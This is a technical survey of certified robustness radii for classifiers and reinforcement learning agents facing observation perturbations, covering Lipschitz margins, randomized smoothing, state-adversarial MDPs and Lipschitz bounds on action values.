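# Certified robustness radius for reinforcement learning, derived from Lipschitz continuity of Markov decision processes

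## The certified radius of a classifier, and the decision problem it must be carried into

If an input changes by less than the certified robustness radius, some stated property of a system's output is proven to stay the same. The idea developed in image classification, where the property is the predicted label. The problem is harder in reinforcement learning, where a system called the agent takes a sequence of actions in an environment that responds to each one. The property to certify may then be a single action or the total reward the agent collects over time. In both settings, a proof can start from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input.

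*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the method, traces the subject to Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip a classifier's prediction. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke many of them. Testing a classifier against known attacks cannot show that it will withstand unknown ones, so researchers began to look for guarantees.

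### From a margin to a radius

A function F is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Any such L is a Lipschitz constant of F. For example, the function 3x has constant 3. The function x² has constant 2 between −1 and 1, but it has none on the whole number line because it grows steeper without limit. The double bars denote the Euclidean norm, which measures a vector's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

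A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so the Lipschitz condition has to apply to the scores. The margin m(x) is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores at x.

Suppose that every single score has Lipschitz constant L, and that someone adds a perturbation δ to the input. The top score can fall by at most L‖δ‖. Any rival score can rise by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2L‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as

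‖δ‖ < m(x) / (2L).

Within that distance the label cannot change.

A better radius is available if L bounds the whole vector of scores at once. Let a be the fall in the top score and b the rise in a rival. The Euclidean bound gives a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², so the two scores cannot both move by the full L‖δ‖. Under this constraint the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each, and the gap then shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖. The label holds as long as

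‖δ‖ < m(x) / (√2·L).

Suppose a classifier's two highest scores at some input are 2.0 and 1.2, a margin of 0.8, and L = 4. If L bounds each score separately, the radius is 0.8/8 = 0.10. If it bounds the whole score vector, the radius is 0.8/(4√2), or about 0.14. The larger radius requires the stronger assumption, because two scores that each have constant 4 can both change at their maximum rate at once. The pair then has constant 4√2, and the second formula also gives 0.10. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the result for general p-norms, and Brau and colleagues give the factor that replaces √2 as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the maximum norm, which is the size of the largest entry, this factor is 2.

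The robust radius, which is the true distance to the nearest label-changing input, may be much larger than 0.10 or 0.14, because few functions change at their maximum rate in exactly the direction that closes the gap. The proof also requires L to be an upper bound, since dividing by too small a constant inflates the radius. The proof guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier that mislabels x assigns the same wrong label throughout the certified ball.

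Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave what they present as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. They credit earlier work with proposing to bound the slope of each score over the whole input space, and they note that the slope of a difference between two scores is at most the sum of their slopes, which is where the 2 in m/(2L) comes from. Their own theorem uses the slope of the difference directly, so changes common to both scores cancel, and it needs that slope only inside a ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is the smaller of R and the score difference divided by the slope, minimized over rival labels and then maximized over R. In their experiments, these local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The local bounds take more computation, and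 the paper derives them only for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer.

A year later, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) returned to a single global constant and proved the √2 version, in which an input keeps its label if its margin is at least √2·L‖δ‖. A global constant is easy to bound by multiplying the constants of successive layers, but the bound can be very loose. In a small network with ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the estimated true constant, and the median certified radius was 0.012. Adding the required margin to the training objective reduced the ratio to 1.42 and raised the median radius to 1.02. A Lipschitz constant computed after training is therefore rarely useful, and most later designs build the network from layers whose constant is at most 1.

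### The radius from added noise

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier at all and changes only the way one queries it. Let f be the base classifier and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + η. Write p_A for the probability of that label and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its label for every Euclidean perturbation smaller than

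R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The proof for two labels works by identifying the least favourable base classifier f. Moving the input by δ shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by δ. Among all base classifiers that give label A with probability p_A at x, the one whose probability of A falls most under this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because such a classifier exists, nobody can certify a larger ball from the probabilities alone.

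Like the earlier radii, this one is a margin divided by a constant. The score Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) for label c has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any f. The margin in these scores is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and dividing it by 2/σ gives R, as Brau and colleagues show. Smoothing thus provides the Lipschitz constant that an ordinary network lacks. However, the guarantee applies to g, and nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network. In practice, one bounds them by sampling the noise many times, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original experiments needed up to 100,000 samples per image, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

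Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are still the two leading approaches to Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report 81.7% at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size can shift one pixel value by 36 of its 255 levels. At three times that radius, certified accuracy is 55.8%, compared with 92.7% accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet, their two-billion-parameter network certifies 41.2% at 36/255, and a version trained for larger perturbations certifies 22.4% at radius 1. Smoothing does better at radius 1, where Cohen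 and colleagues certified about 37% in 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) claimed new best results for smoothing on both datasets. They use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, and train the classifier to withstand that model's errors. Hu and colleagues object that the error rate of smoothing certificates, though typically under 0.1%, is still too high where security is at stake.

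### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

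For example, an agent might have to keep a pendulum upright on a motorised pivot. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular speed. At each step, the agent pushes left or right. The reward for a step is close to 1 when the pendulum is nearly upright and close to 0 when it hangs down. The laws of motion determine the transitions.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability π(a | s) for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

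r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later than another counts for about 0.37 as much, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The value V_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value V_π(s′) of the next state s′. If the pendulum has begun to tip to the left, a push to the right might have an action value of 90 and a push to the left a value of 60, because after the push to the left the pendulum falls and the agent needs many steps to swing it up again. If the pendulum is standing still at the top, the two pushes have nearly the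 same action value.

Many agents estimate Q for every available action and take the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent is formally a classifier, with states as inputs, actions as labels, and action values as scores. Its margin at a state s is the value gap Δ(s), the difference between the best and second-best action values. The radius m/(2L) therefore applies to the agent's choice at any one state if a Lipschitz constant for Q is available.

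### An adversary who changes only what the agent sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the relevant attack as a state-adversarial MDP. At each step, an adversary ν replaces the agent's observation of the true state s with a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). Here we take B(s) to be all states within distance ε of s. The agent picks its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the reward and next state depend on that action and the true state s.

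Their illustration is a car that steers by satellite positioning. The reading is slightly off, so a left turn that would be safe at the observed location takes the car into a wall at its actual location. Similarly, if the pendulum leans two degrees to the left and the adversary reports one degree to the right, the agent pushes left and speeds up the fall.

Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is a fixed rule which depends only on the current state. They show that the worst adversary of this kind has no need of randomness, and they leave adversaries with memory to future work. Once π and ν are both fixed, the two merge into a single policy, and the ordinary theory of MDPs applies to it. The value of π under the worst adversary, written Ṽ, satisfies

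Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, while the transitions and rewards use the true state s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to Ṽ, so one can compute exactly how badly a given policy performs in a small MDP with known transitions and rewards.

The best ordinary policy can do very badly under attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a world with three states and two actions, where action 2 earns 1 in the first state, action 1 earns 1 in the other two, and the wrong action always earns 0. Without an adversary, the best policy earns 1 at every step, a return of 100 when γ = 0.99. Suppose an adversary shows the agent the second state whenever the true state is the first, and the first state whenever the true state is either of the others. The same policy then picks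 the wrong action every time and earns nothing. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin ignores its observations, so the attack does not affect it, and its expected return is 50.

The example also shows that the best policy without an attack may be a poor choice under one. Zhang and colleagues prove the stronger result that some state-adversarial MDPs have no policy that is best in every state, because protecting the value of one state lowers the value of another. Certification avoids this difficulty by taking the policy as given and bounding the harm an attack can do to it.

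In two other kinds of robustness model, the agent sees the true state. In a robust MDP, an opponent picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set, which suits errors in the pendulum's assumed mass or length. In models with perturbed actions, the opponent alters the action after the agent has chosen it.

### What the classifier's problem leaves out

Mislabeling one image doesn't change the next image a classifier receives, but a wrong push leaves the pendulum at a different angle and speed, and the agent has to act from there. The damage depends on whether and how quickly the system recovers, and on how heavily γ weights the steps after the mistake.

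The adversary also acts at every step, so a limit of ε per observation permits 200 coordinated perturbations over an episode of 200 steps. The adversary may steer the pendulum early on toward states where the value gap is narrow, then change the agent's action there with a perturbation that would have failed at the start. A certificate at the first state covers only the first action. Extending the guarantee to the whole episode requires a certificate at every state the agent may reach, or a bound on what happens when some certificates fail. It also requires specifying whether ε limits the perturbation to each observation or the sum over the episode.

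Finally, wrong actions can reduce the return by different amounts, whereas certified accuracy counts every wrong label the same. The scores of 2.0 and 1.2 in the classifier example show only which label ranks higher and how far the two are from a tie. If they were action values, the margin of 0.8 would be the expected return the agent loses by choosing the second action once and then following its policy undisturbed. An agent balancing a pendulum may choose the wrong push dozens of times and lose a tenth of a unit each time, while an agent driving beside a wall can lose all its remaining return on a single wrong turn.

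## What a radius for a sequential decision-maker must state

Specifying a classifier's radius requires only an input and a norm, because the label is always what must stay the same and the adversary perturbs the input once. An agent's radius also depends on which property must stay the same, at which states, and how the adversary may spread its perturbations over time. Two certificates with a radius of 0.1 can therefore give very different guarantees.

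### The choices behind a definition

The guaranteed property may be the agent's action, its return, or its compliance with a safety limit. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is far away, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A guarantee on every action applies equally at both moments, whereas a guarantee on return can allow the harmless mistake. Neither guarantee covers safety if the reward omits the harm. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) separates a safety cost from the reward and derives an optimal adversary for each.

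A certificate may hold at a single state, at states sampled from recorded episodes, at every state the agent can reach, or at every state in the model. The centre of the ball also matters. A tester who knows the true state s can centre the ball on it, but a deployed agent knows only the observation ŝ. Because distance is symmetric, an attack that moves the observation by at most ε leaves the true state within ε of ŝ. If the policy chooses the same action at every state within ε of ŝ, the agent therefore acts as it would have without the attack.

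The norm determines which distortions count as small. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary change an Atari game screen by a Euclidean distance of 500. That is enough to change every pixel by about 2.73 grey levels or to turn three black pixels white. A maximum-norm limit of 2.73 allows the first change but not the second.

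If the limit applies to the whole episode rather than to each observation, the adversary can save its effort for the steps that matter most, such as the moment the ball reaches the paddle.

Kumar and colleagues' adversary can use all the states, observations and actions so far to choose each perturbation, whereas Zhang and colleagues' adversary follows a fixed rule. Adapting in this way gives the adversary no advantage if the limit applies per step and the policy is memoryless, meaning that it uses only the current observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, once π is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. In a discounted MDP, remembering the past never improves on the best memoryless rule, though in an episode of fixed length the rule may also need to use the step number. Under a limit on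 the whole episode, adapting helps because the best perturbation depends on how much of the budget remains.

Finally, a guarantee on return must specify a tolerance or a threshold, and which statistic of the return it applies to. Most work uses the expectation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies (1/β)·log E[exp(β · return)] with β < 0. For β near 0, this is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Because β is negative, variance lowers the value, so a policy whose return varies widely can fall below a threshold that its expected return exceeds.

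### Three radii

Let π be a deterministic policy and d a distance between states. The action radius at s is

ρ_act(s) = inf{ d(s, ŝ) : π(ŝ) ≠ π(s) },

the distance to the nearest observation that changes the action. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use this definition with the maximum norm in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, which presents a training method called SortRL. The action stays the same at every distance strictly below ρ_act(s). At exactly that distance it may change. A constant policy, which takes the same action everywhere, has an infinite action radius.

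For the return radius, write V_π∘ν(s₀) for the expected return from the start state s₀ when the agent follows π and the adversary ν distorts its observations. With a tolerance τ ≥ 0,

ρ_ret(s₀) = sup{ ε ≥ 0 : V_π(s₀) − inf_ν V_π∘ν(s₀) ≤ τ },

where ν ranges over all adversaries that keep d(s, ν(s)) ≤ ε at every state. Raising ε only gives the adversary more options, so the worst-case loss never shrinks as ε grows. The supremum is the point beyond which it exceeds τ.

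The episode-budget radius limits the perturbations δ₁, …, δ_T of a T-step episode together. For a return threshold v,

ρ_epi(s₀) = sup{ R ≥ 0 : expected return ≥ v whenever √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ R }.

Kumar and colleagues certify this quantity. Li, Panda and Xiang replace the squares and the square root with p-th powers and a p-th root. Setting v = V_π(s₀) − τ makes the threshold match the tolerance of the return radius.

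These are all robust radii, and a certified radius is a proven lower bound on one of them. For example, Nie and colleagues prove that half the margin between their network's two highest action scores is a lower bound on ρ_act(s). Attacks give upper bounds. If a perturbation of size 0.3 changes the action, the action radius is at most 0.3. When the best certificate is 0.05 and the smallest successful attack found has size 0.3, the true radius may be anywhere between them, and either the proof or the attack may be weak.

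With a single step, all three definitions reduce to the classifier's radius. Suppose the state is an image, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for the label the classifier gives the unperturbed image and 0 for any other. The action radius is the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The return drops from 1 to 0 when the label changes, so the return radius is the same distance for any tolerance below 1. The norm of a single perturbation is also the total norm, so the episode-budget radius is the same too, for any threshold above 0 and up to 1. If the reward were instead 1 for the true label, the definitions could disagree. A misclassified image would start with a return of 0, which no attack could lower, so its return radius would be infinite.

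Over several steps, the return radius is at least as large as the smallest action radius among the states that the undisturbed agent can reach. Smaller perturbations change no action, so the attacked agent passes through the same states with the same probabilities. The return radius may be much larger, since many changes of action lower the return by little or nothing.

### Robustness relative to what

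The return radius compares an agent's return under attack with its return without the attack. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao et al., 2024) makes the same comparison for random noise. A fixed kernel T(y | x) gives the probability that the agent observes y when the true state is x. The noise turns the policy π into a disturbed policy ⟨π, T⟩, which takes action u in state x with probability Σ_y T(y | x)·π(u | y). The paper defines robustness regret as J(π) − J(⟨π, T⟩), where J is the expected return averaged over start states, and calls π κ-robust against T if the regret is at most κ.

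Here κ corresponds to the tolerance τ, but the definition contains no distance and no worst case. A policy may therefore be κ-robust against ordinary sensor noise and still fail against a deliberate attack of the same size. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that an adversary is the special case in which T puts probability 1 on a single false observation. If the start state is fixed and π is τ-robust against every kernel that keeps observations within ε of the true state, then its return radius is at least ε. Regret can also be negative, because noise may improve a bad policy, whereas the loss in the return radius is always at least zero because the adversary may report the true state.

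Under both definitions, an agent can be perfectly robust and still useless. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that constant policies have zero regret under every kernel. They also observe that if every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are maximally robust. A pendulum agent that always pushes left has an infinite action radius and an infinite return radius, even though it lets the pendulum fall. A radius therefore means little unless it is reported with V_π(s₀). Their method accounts for both robustness and return by first fixing how much return the designer will give up relative to the best policy, then minimizing κ among the policies within that limit.

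### Some state always has an action radius of zero

A set of states is open if it contains a small ball around each of its states. A space is connected if it is not the union of two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. Intervals and planes are connected, and so is the space of all pendulum angles and speeds.

Let π be a deterministic policy with finitely many actions on a connected state space. If π takes at least two different actions across the state space, then the infimum of its action radii over all states is zero.

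To prove this, suppose instead that every state had an action radius of at least some r > 0. Pick an action a that π takes somewhere, and let S_a be the set of states where π takes it. The ball of radius r around any state in S_a lies entirely in S_a, so S_a is open. By the same reasoning, the set of states for each other action is open, and so is the union of those sets. S_a and this union are non-empty and disjoint, and together they cover the whole space, which is impossible in a connected space.

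The argument works even if r varies from state to state, as long as it is positive everywhere, so some state must have an action radius of exactly zero. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves the corresponding result for classifiers by following the line between two inputs with different labels until the label changes. The argument also works when the number of actions is infinite. If the agent chooses a motor torque from a continuous range, requiring π(ŝ) to equal π(s) exactly is too strict, and the definition has to allow the torque to change by some stated amount.

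Suppose a pendulum agent pushes right when the pendulum leans left and pushes left otherwise, and we measure distance by angle alone. The action radius at each state is the size of the lean. A requirement that the radius be at least two degrees fails whenever the pendulum is less than two degrees from upright, where a successful agent keeps it nearly all the time. The two pushes have almost the same action value there, so choosing the wrong one reduces the expected return only slightly.

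Nie and colleagues formulate training as maximizing expected return subject to an action radius above ε at every state. On a connected state space, only constant policies satisfy that constraint. For the pendulum, the best such policy would push in one direction forever. Their supporting result is that an attack of size ε cannot reduce the return if every action radius is large enough. This is still true (with a strict inequality, to exclude a change at exactly distance ε), but on a connected state space it applies only to policies that ignore their observations.

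The constraint is easier to satisfy when the true states are separate points, such as the frames of a video game. But an adversary can show images that lie between frames, and the agent's action on such an image must match its action on every frame within ε of it. Two frames with different actions must therefore be more than 2ε apart, or the image halfway between them would need both actions. SortRL does not enforce this constraint. Its training adds a penalty for small margins, averaged over states recorded from a teacher agent, and drops the penalty wherever the new agent disagrees with the teacher or the margin is already large. This training can give many of the recorded states a large radius, which the theorem does not rule out.

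*Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes a scheme for classifiers in which inputs near a decision boundary receive an extra label, meaning that no reliable prediction is possible. Any two nearby inputs then share a label, or at least one of them has the extra label. An agent cannot decline to act, so the extra label has to trigger an action, such as braking, and an adversary can then provoke unnecessary braking.

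### Converting between budgets

Suppose someone has certified a return threshold against every attack with total Euclidean norm up to R over T steps. An attack that stays within ε at each step has a total norm of at most √(Tε²) = ε√T. The certificate therefore covers every per-step limit up to

ε = R/√T.

A per-step certificate of ε covers every total budget up to ε, because ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ≤ ε² implies ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every step.

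For an episode of 200 steps, a certificate for a total budget of 1 in the 2-norm also covers a per-step limit of about 0.071. A certificate for that per-step limit covers a total budget of only 0.071, so converting there and back shrinks the radius by a factor of √200, or about 14. Neither conversion can be improved without knowing more about the agent, because an adversary that uses the full per-step limit ε at each of T steps reaches a total of exactly ε√T, and an adversary with a total budget may use all of it on one observation. For a budget in the p-norm, T^(1/p) replaces √T.

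The difference is even larger for images. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, so changing every pixel by one grey level moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 183. A certificate that covers this change at each of 200 steps needs a total budget of about 2,590.

Both conversions assume that the two certificates use the same start state and return threshold, and that the original proof covers an adversary at least as capable as the new one. For a memoryless policy under a per-step limit, a proof against memoryless adversaries is enough, because adapting to past steps gives the adversary no advantage.

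### When two states look the same

Let s₁ and s₂ be states with different best actions, and let o be an observation that the adversary may show in either state. Such an observation exists whenever the two states lie within 2ε of each other and the adversary may show the point halfway between them. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the value gaps at the two states, computed from the action values of the best undisturbed policy. Suppose a memoryless agent that sees o takes the best action for s₁ with probability q.

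If the true state is s₁, the agent takes a worse action with probability 1 − q. It loses at least (1 − q)Δ₁ compared with the best undisturbed return, even if everything goes perfectly afterwards. If the true state is s₂, it loses at least qΔ₂. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at q = Δ₁/(Δ₁ + Δ₂). No memoryless policy can therefore keep both losses below

Δ₁Δ₂/(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

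In the earlier pendulum example, a right push was worth 90 and a left push 60 when the pendulum had begun to tip left. Suppose the adversary reports an upright pendulum both in this state and in its mirror image. In each state, the better push is worth 30 more than the other, so every memoryless policy loses at least 15 in one of the two states, and a deterministic policy loses at least 30.

An agent with memory can do better because earlier observations can rule out some states. If the pendulum clearly leaned left a moment ago, it cannot yet lean right, whatever the current observation shows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) had noted that problems with incomplete observations typically require policies that use the history.

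Kaplowitz and colleagues measured the effect in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, over twelve decisions. From the default start, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal whatever the agent observed, so no attack could lower its value. They therefore started the game from one of two screens with equal probability. The screens were 487 apart, so an adversary with a budget of 500 could make one look like the other. The best achievable value was 0.857 without an adversary. With an adversary, it fell to about 0.759 when neither the agent nor the adversary had memory, and to 0.817 when both did.

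Memory can also hurt the agent if the adversary has it too. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand, the agent chooses between two opening actions, chance determines the next state, and the adversary misreports that state. The agent's value is 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both have memory, because the adversary can then base its lie on the opening action. These are equilibrium values, with each side playing its best strategy against the other, so they do not measure how well any fixed policy withstands attack.

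### Whether a best policy exists

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. This guarantee no longer holds when an adversary can alter the agent's observations, and a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows why. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 only in the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 only in the other two, and the adversary can report any state to the agent.

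Always taking action 1 returns 0 from the first state and 100 from either of the others. Always taking action 2 cycles through all three states and earns 1 per cycle, or about 33 in total. Every other deterministic policy uses both actions, so the adversary can make the agent take the wrong one and keep the return at 0. So no deterministic policy matches the coin toss's return of 50 from every state.

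A policy that was best from every state would need to earn at least 50 from the first state and 100 from each of the other two. To earn 100, the agent must take action 1 with certainty in the second and third states, even when the adversary reports that it is in the first. A memoryless agent then also takes action 1 when it really is in the first state, and earns nothing there.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would help, and Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that it does not. Suppose an agent with memory starts in the first state and the adversary reports honestly. To earn anything, the agent must eventually try action 2, after some number n of reports of the first state. If the true state is the third one, the adversary can send the same n reports. The agent then takes action 1 and stays in the third state until it has seen all n reports, when it tries action 2 and loses a reward,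 so its return from the third state is below 100.

The difficulty arises when one policy must be best from every start state. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that a best policy with memory always exists if the distribution of start states is fixed and the sets of states, actions and observations are finite, but finding a good policy may still take too long. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an adversary with only one permitted report in each state, so the agent must plan with a fixed but incomplete sensor. Finding an optimal memoryless policy for that problem is already NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, but certifying a given policy avoids this search.

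*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recovers a policy that is best from every state by assuming that, for each state, the set of optimal actions is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around it. The best ordinary policy is then deterministic, memoryless and optimal under attack as well. But the connectedness argument for single actions also applies to sets of optimal actions. On a connected state space, the assumption therefore implies that the same actions are optimal everywhere, so a constant policy is already best. The theorem is nontrivial only when the state space is disconnected.

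Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that few states violate the assumption. They prove that all such states lie within ε of a tie between actions or a jump in the optimal action values, and estimate the volume of these states at around ε^d in d dimensions. That estimate would fit ties at isolated points. On a connected space, however, the ties and jumps must form a boundary between regions with different optimal actions, and the volume near a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. In the pendulum's two-dimensional state space, the states within 0.01 of a boundary curve of length 1 cover an area of about 0.02, whereas ε² is 0.0001. Even a small volume can matter if the agent spends most of its time there, as it does when balancing a pendulum.

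A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), builds the condition into the adversary, which may show only states that have the same optimal action as the true state. The adversary therefore cannot make the optimal policy choose a suboptimal action. However, a faulty satellite reading beside a wall could show a state with a different optimal action.

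## How smooth rewards and transitions make action values smooth

The radius m/(2L) also applies to an agent that takes the action with the highest value, but computing it requires a Lipschitz constant L for the action values Q. For an image classifier, L comes from the layers of the network. True action values depend on the environment, because they add up the rewards of every later step, and a small difference between two starting states can grow over those steps. Bounding how fast Q changes therefore requires bounds on how fast the rewards and transitions change.

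### Distances between distributions

A state and an action usually determine only a distribution over next states, so limiting how fast transitions change requires a distance between distributions. One common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It works badly in deterministic environments. Suppose two pendulums have angles that differ by 0.001 degrees, and still differ by 0.001 degrees after the same push. Each next state is certain, so each distribution is a point mass, with all its probability on one state. Being at exactly the first pendulum's new angle has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value. The distance would still be 1 if the angles differed by a millionth of a degree, or by any smaller nonzero amount, so no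 finite Lipschitz constant can bound how fast these transitions change in total variation.

The Kantorovich distance between distributions p and q, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, is

K(p, q) = sup{ |E_p[f] − E_q[f]| : f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 }.

For point masses at x and y, the difference in expectation is |f(x) − f(y)|. This cannot exceed d(x, y), and the function f(z) = d(z, y) reaches that limit, so K equals d(x, y). For the two pendulums after the push, K is therefore 0.001 degrees, which is their actual separation. K(p, q) is also the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn p into q. If two states are 10 units apart, and p assigns them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 while q assigns each 0.5, then a probability of 0.1 must move 10 units, so K is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

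*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) compares total variation distance with Kantorovich distance on pairs of bell curves. Two wide curves with centres 1 apart have a total variation distance of about 0.38 and a Kantorovich distance of 1. Narrowing both curves until they barely overlap raises the total variation distance to nearly 1 but leaves the Kantorovich distance at 1. Moving the narrow curves to 0.4 apart reduces only the Kantorovich distance.

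Total variation is the Kantorovich distance when any two different states are 1 apart. Every transition law then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as Harder and Peitz (2024) note for countable state spaces in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*. But this constant is useless for a robustness radius, because a ball of radius less than 1 contains only its own centre.

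With d for the distances between states and between actions, an MDP is (L_p, L_r)-Lipschitz if, for all states s and ŝ and all actions a and â,

|r(s, a) − r(ŝ, â)| ≤ L_r · (d(s, ŝ) + d(a, â)),

K(p(· | s, a), p(· | ŝ, â)) ≤ L_p · (d(s, ŝ) + d(a, â)).

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes* (Hinderer, 2005) uses the Kantorovich distance for transitions in this way. It also uses a distance between sets for problems where the available actions vary from state to state. *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) defines the Lipschitz MDP in the form above to find how far from a state its best action remains the best.

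The running example uses L_r = 1, L_p = 0.9 and γ = 0.95. If two agents take the same action in states one unit apart, their rewards differ by at most 1, and the distributions of their next states are at most 0.9 apart.

### Action values under a fixed policy

Rachelson and Lagoudakis begin with a policy whose actions also change gradually with the state. A deterministic policy has Lipschitz constant L_π if d(π(s), π(ŝ)) ≤ L_π · d(s, ŝ) for all pairs of states. For a stochastic policy, the Kantorovich distance between the two action distributions replaces d(π(s), π(ŝ)).

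Let Q_n(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of the first n rewards when the agent takes a in s and then follows π. Q_1 is the immediate reward, so its Lipschitz constant is L_1 = L_r. Suppose Q_n has Lipschitz constant L_n. The n-step value of a state is V_n(s) = Q_n(s, π(s)). Moving from s to ŝ changes the state argument of Q_n by d(s, ŝ) and the action argument by at most L_π · d(s, ŝ), so V_n has Lipschitz constant L_n(1 + L_π).

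One more step back in time gives

Q_{n+1}(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V_n(s′)], where s′ follows p(· | s, a).

The reward contributes L_r to the new constant. For the second term, V_n divided by its own constant is a function with constant at most 1, which is exactly the kind of function in the definition of K. Its expectation therefore changes by at most the Kantorovich distance between the two transition distributions, which is at most L_p times the distance between the two state-action pairs. Together,

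L_{n+1} = L_r + γL_p(1 + L_π) · L_n.

Write c for the factor γL_p(1 + L_π). Then L_n = L_r(1 + c + c² + … + c^(n−1)). If c is below 1, the sum converges, and

L_Q = L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)).

When rewards are bounded, Q_n approaches Q_π as n grows. Every Q_n satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with constant L_Q, so the limit Q_π does too.

In c, L_p is the most a transition can multiply a difference between two states, 1 + L_π is the most the policy's reaction can multiply it further, and γ discounts the result. The Lipschitz constant of the action values is finite if the product of these three factors is below 1.

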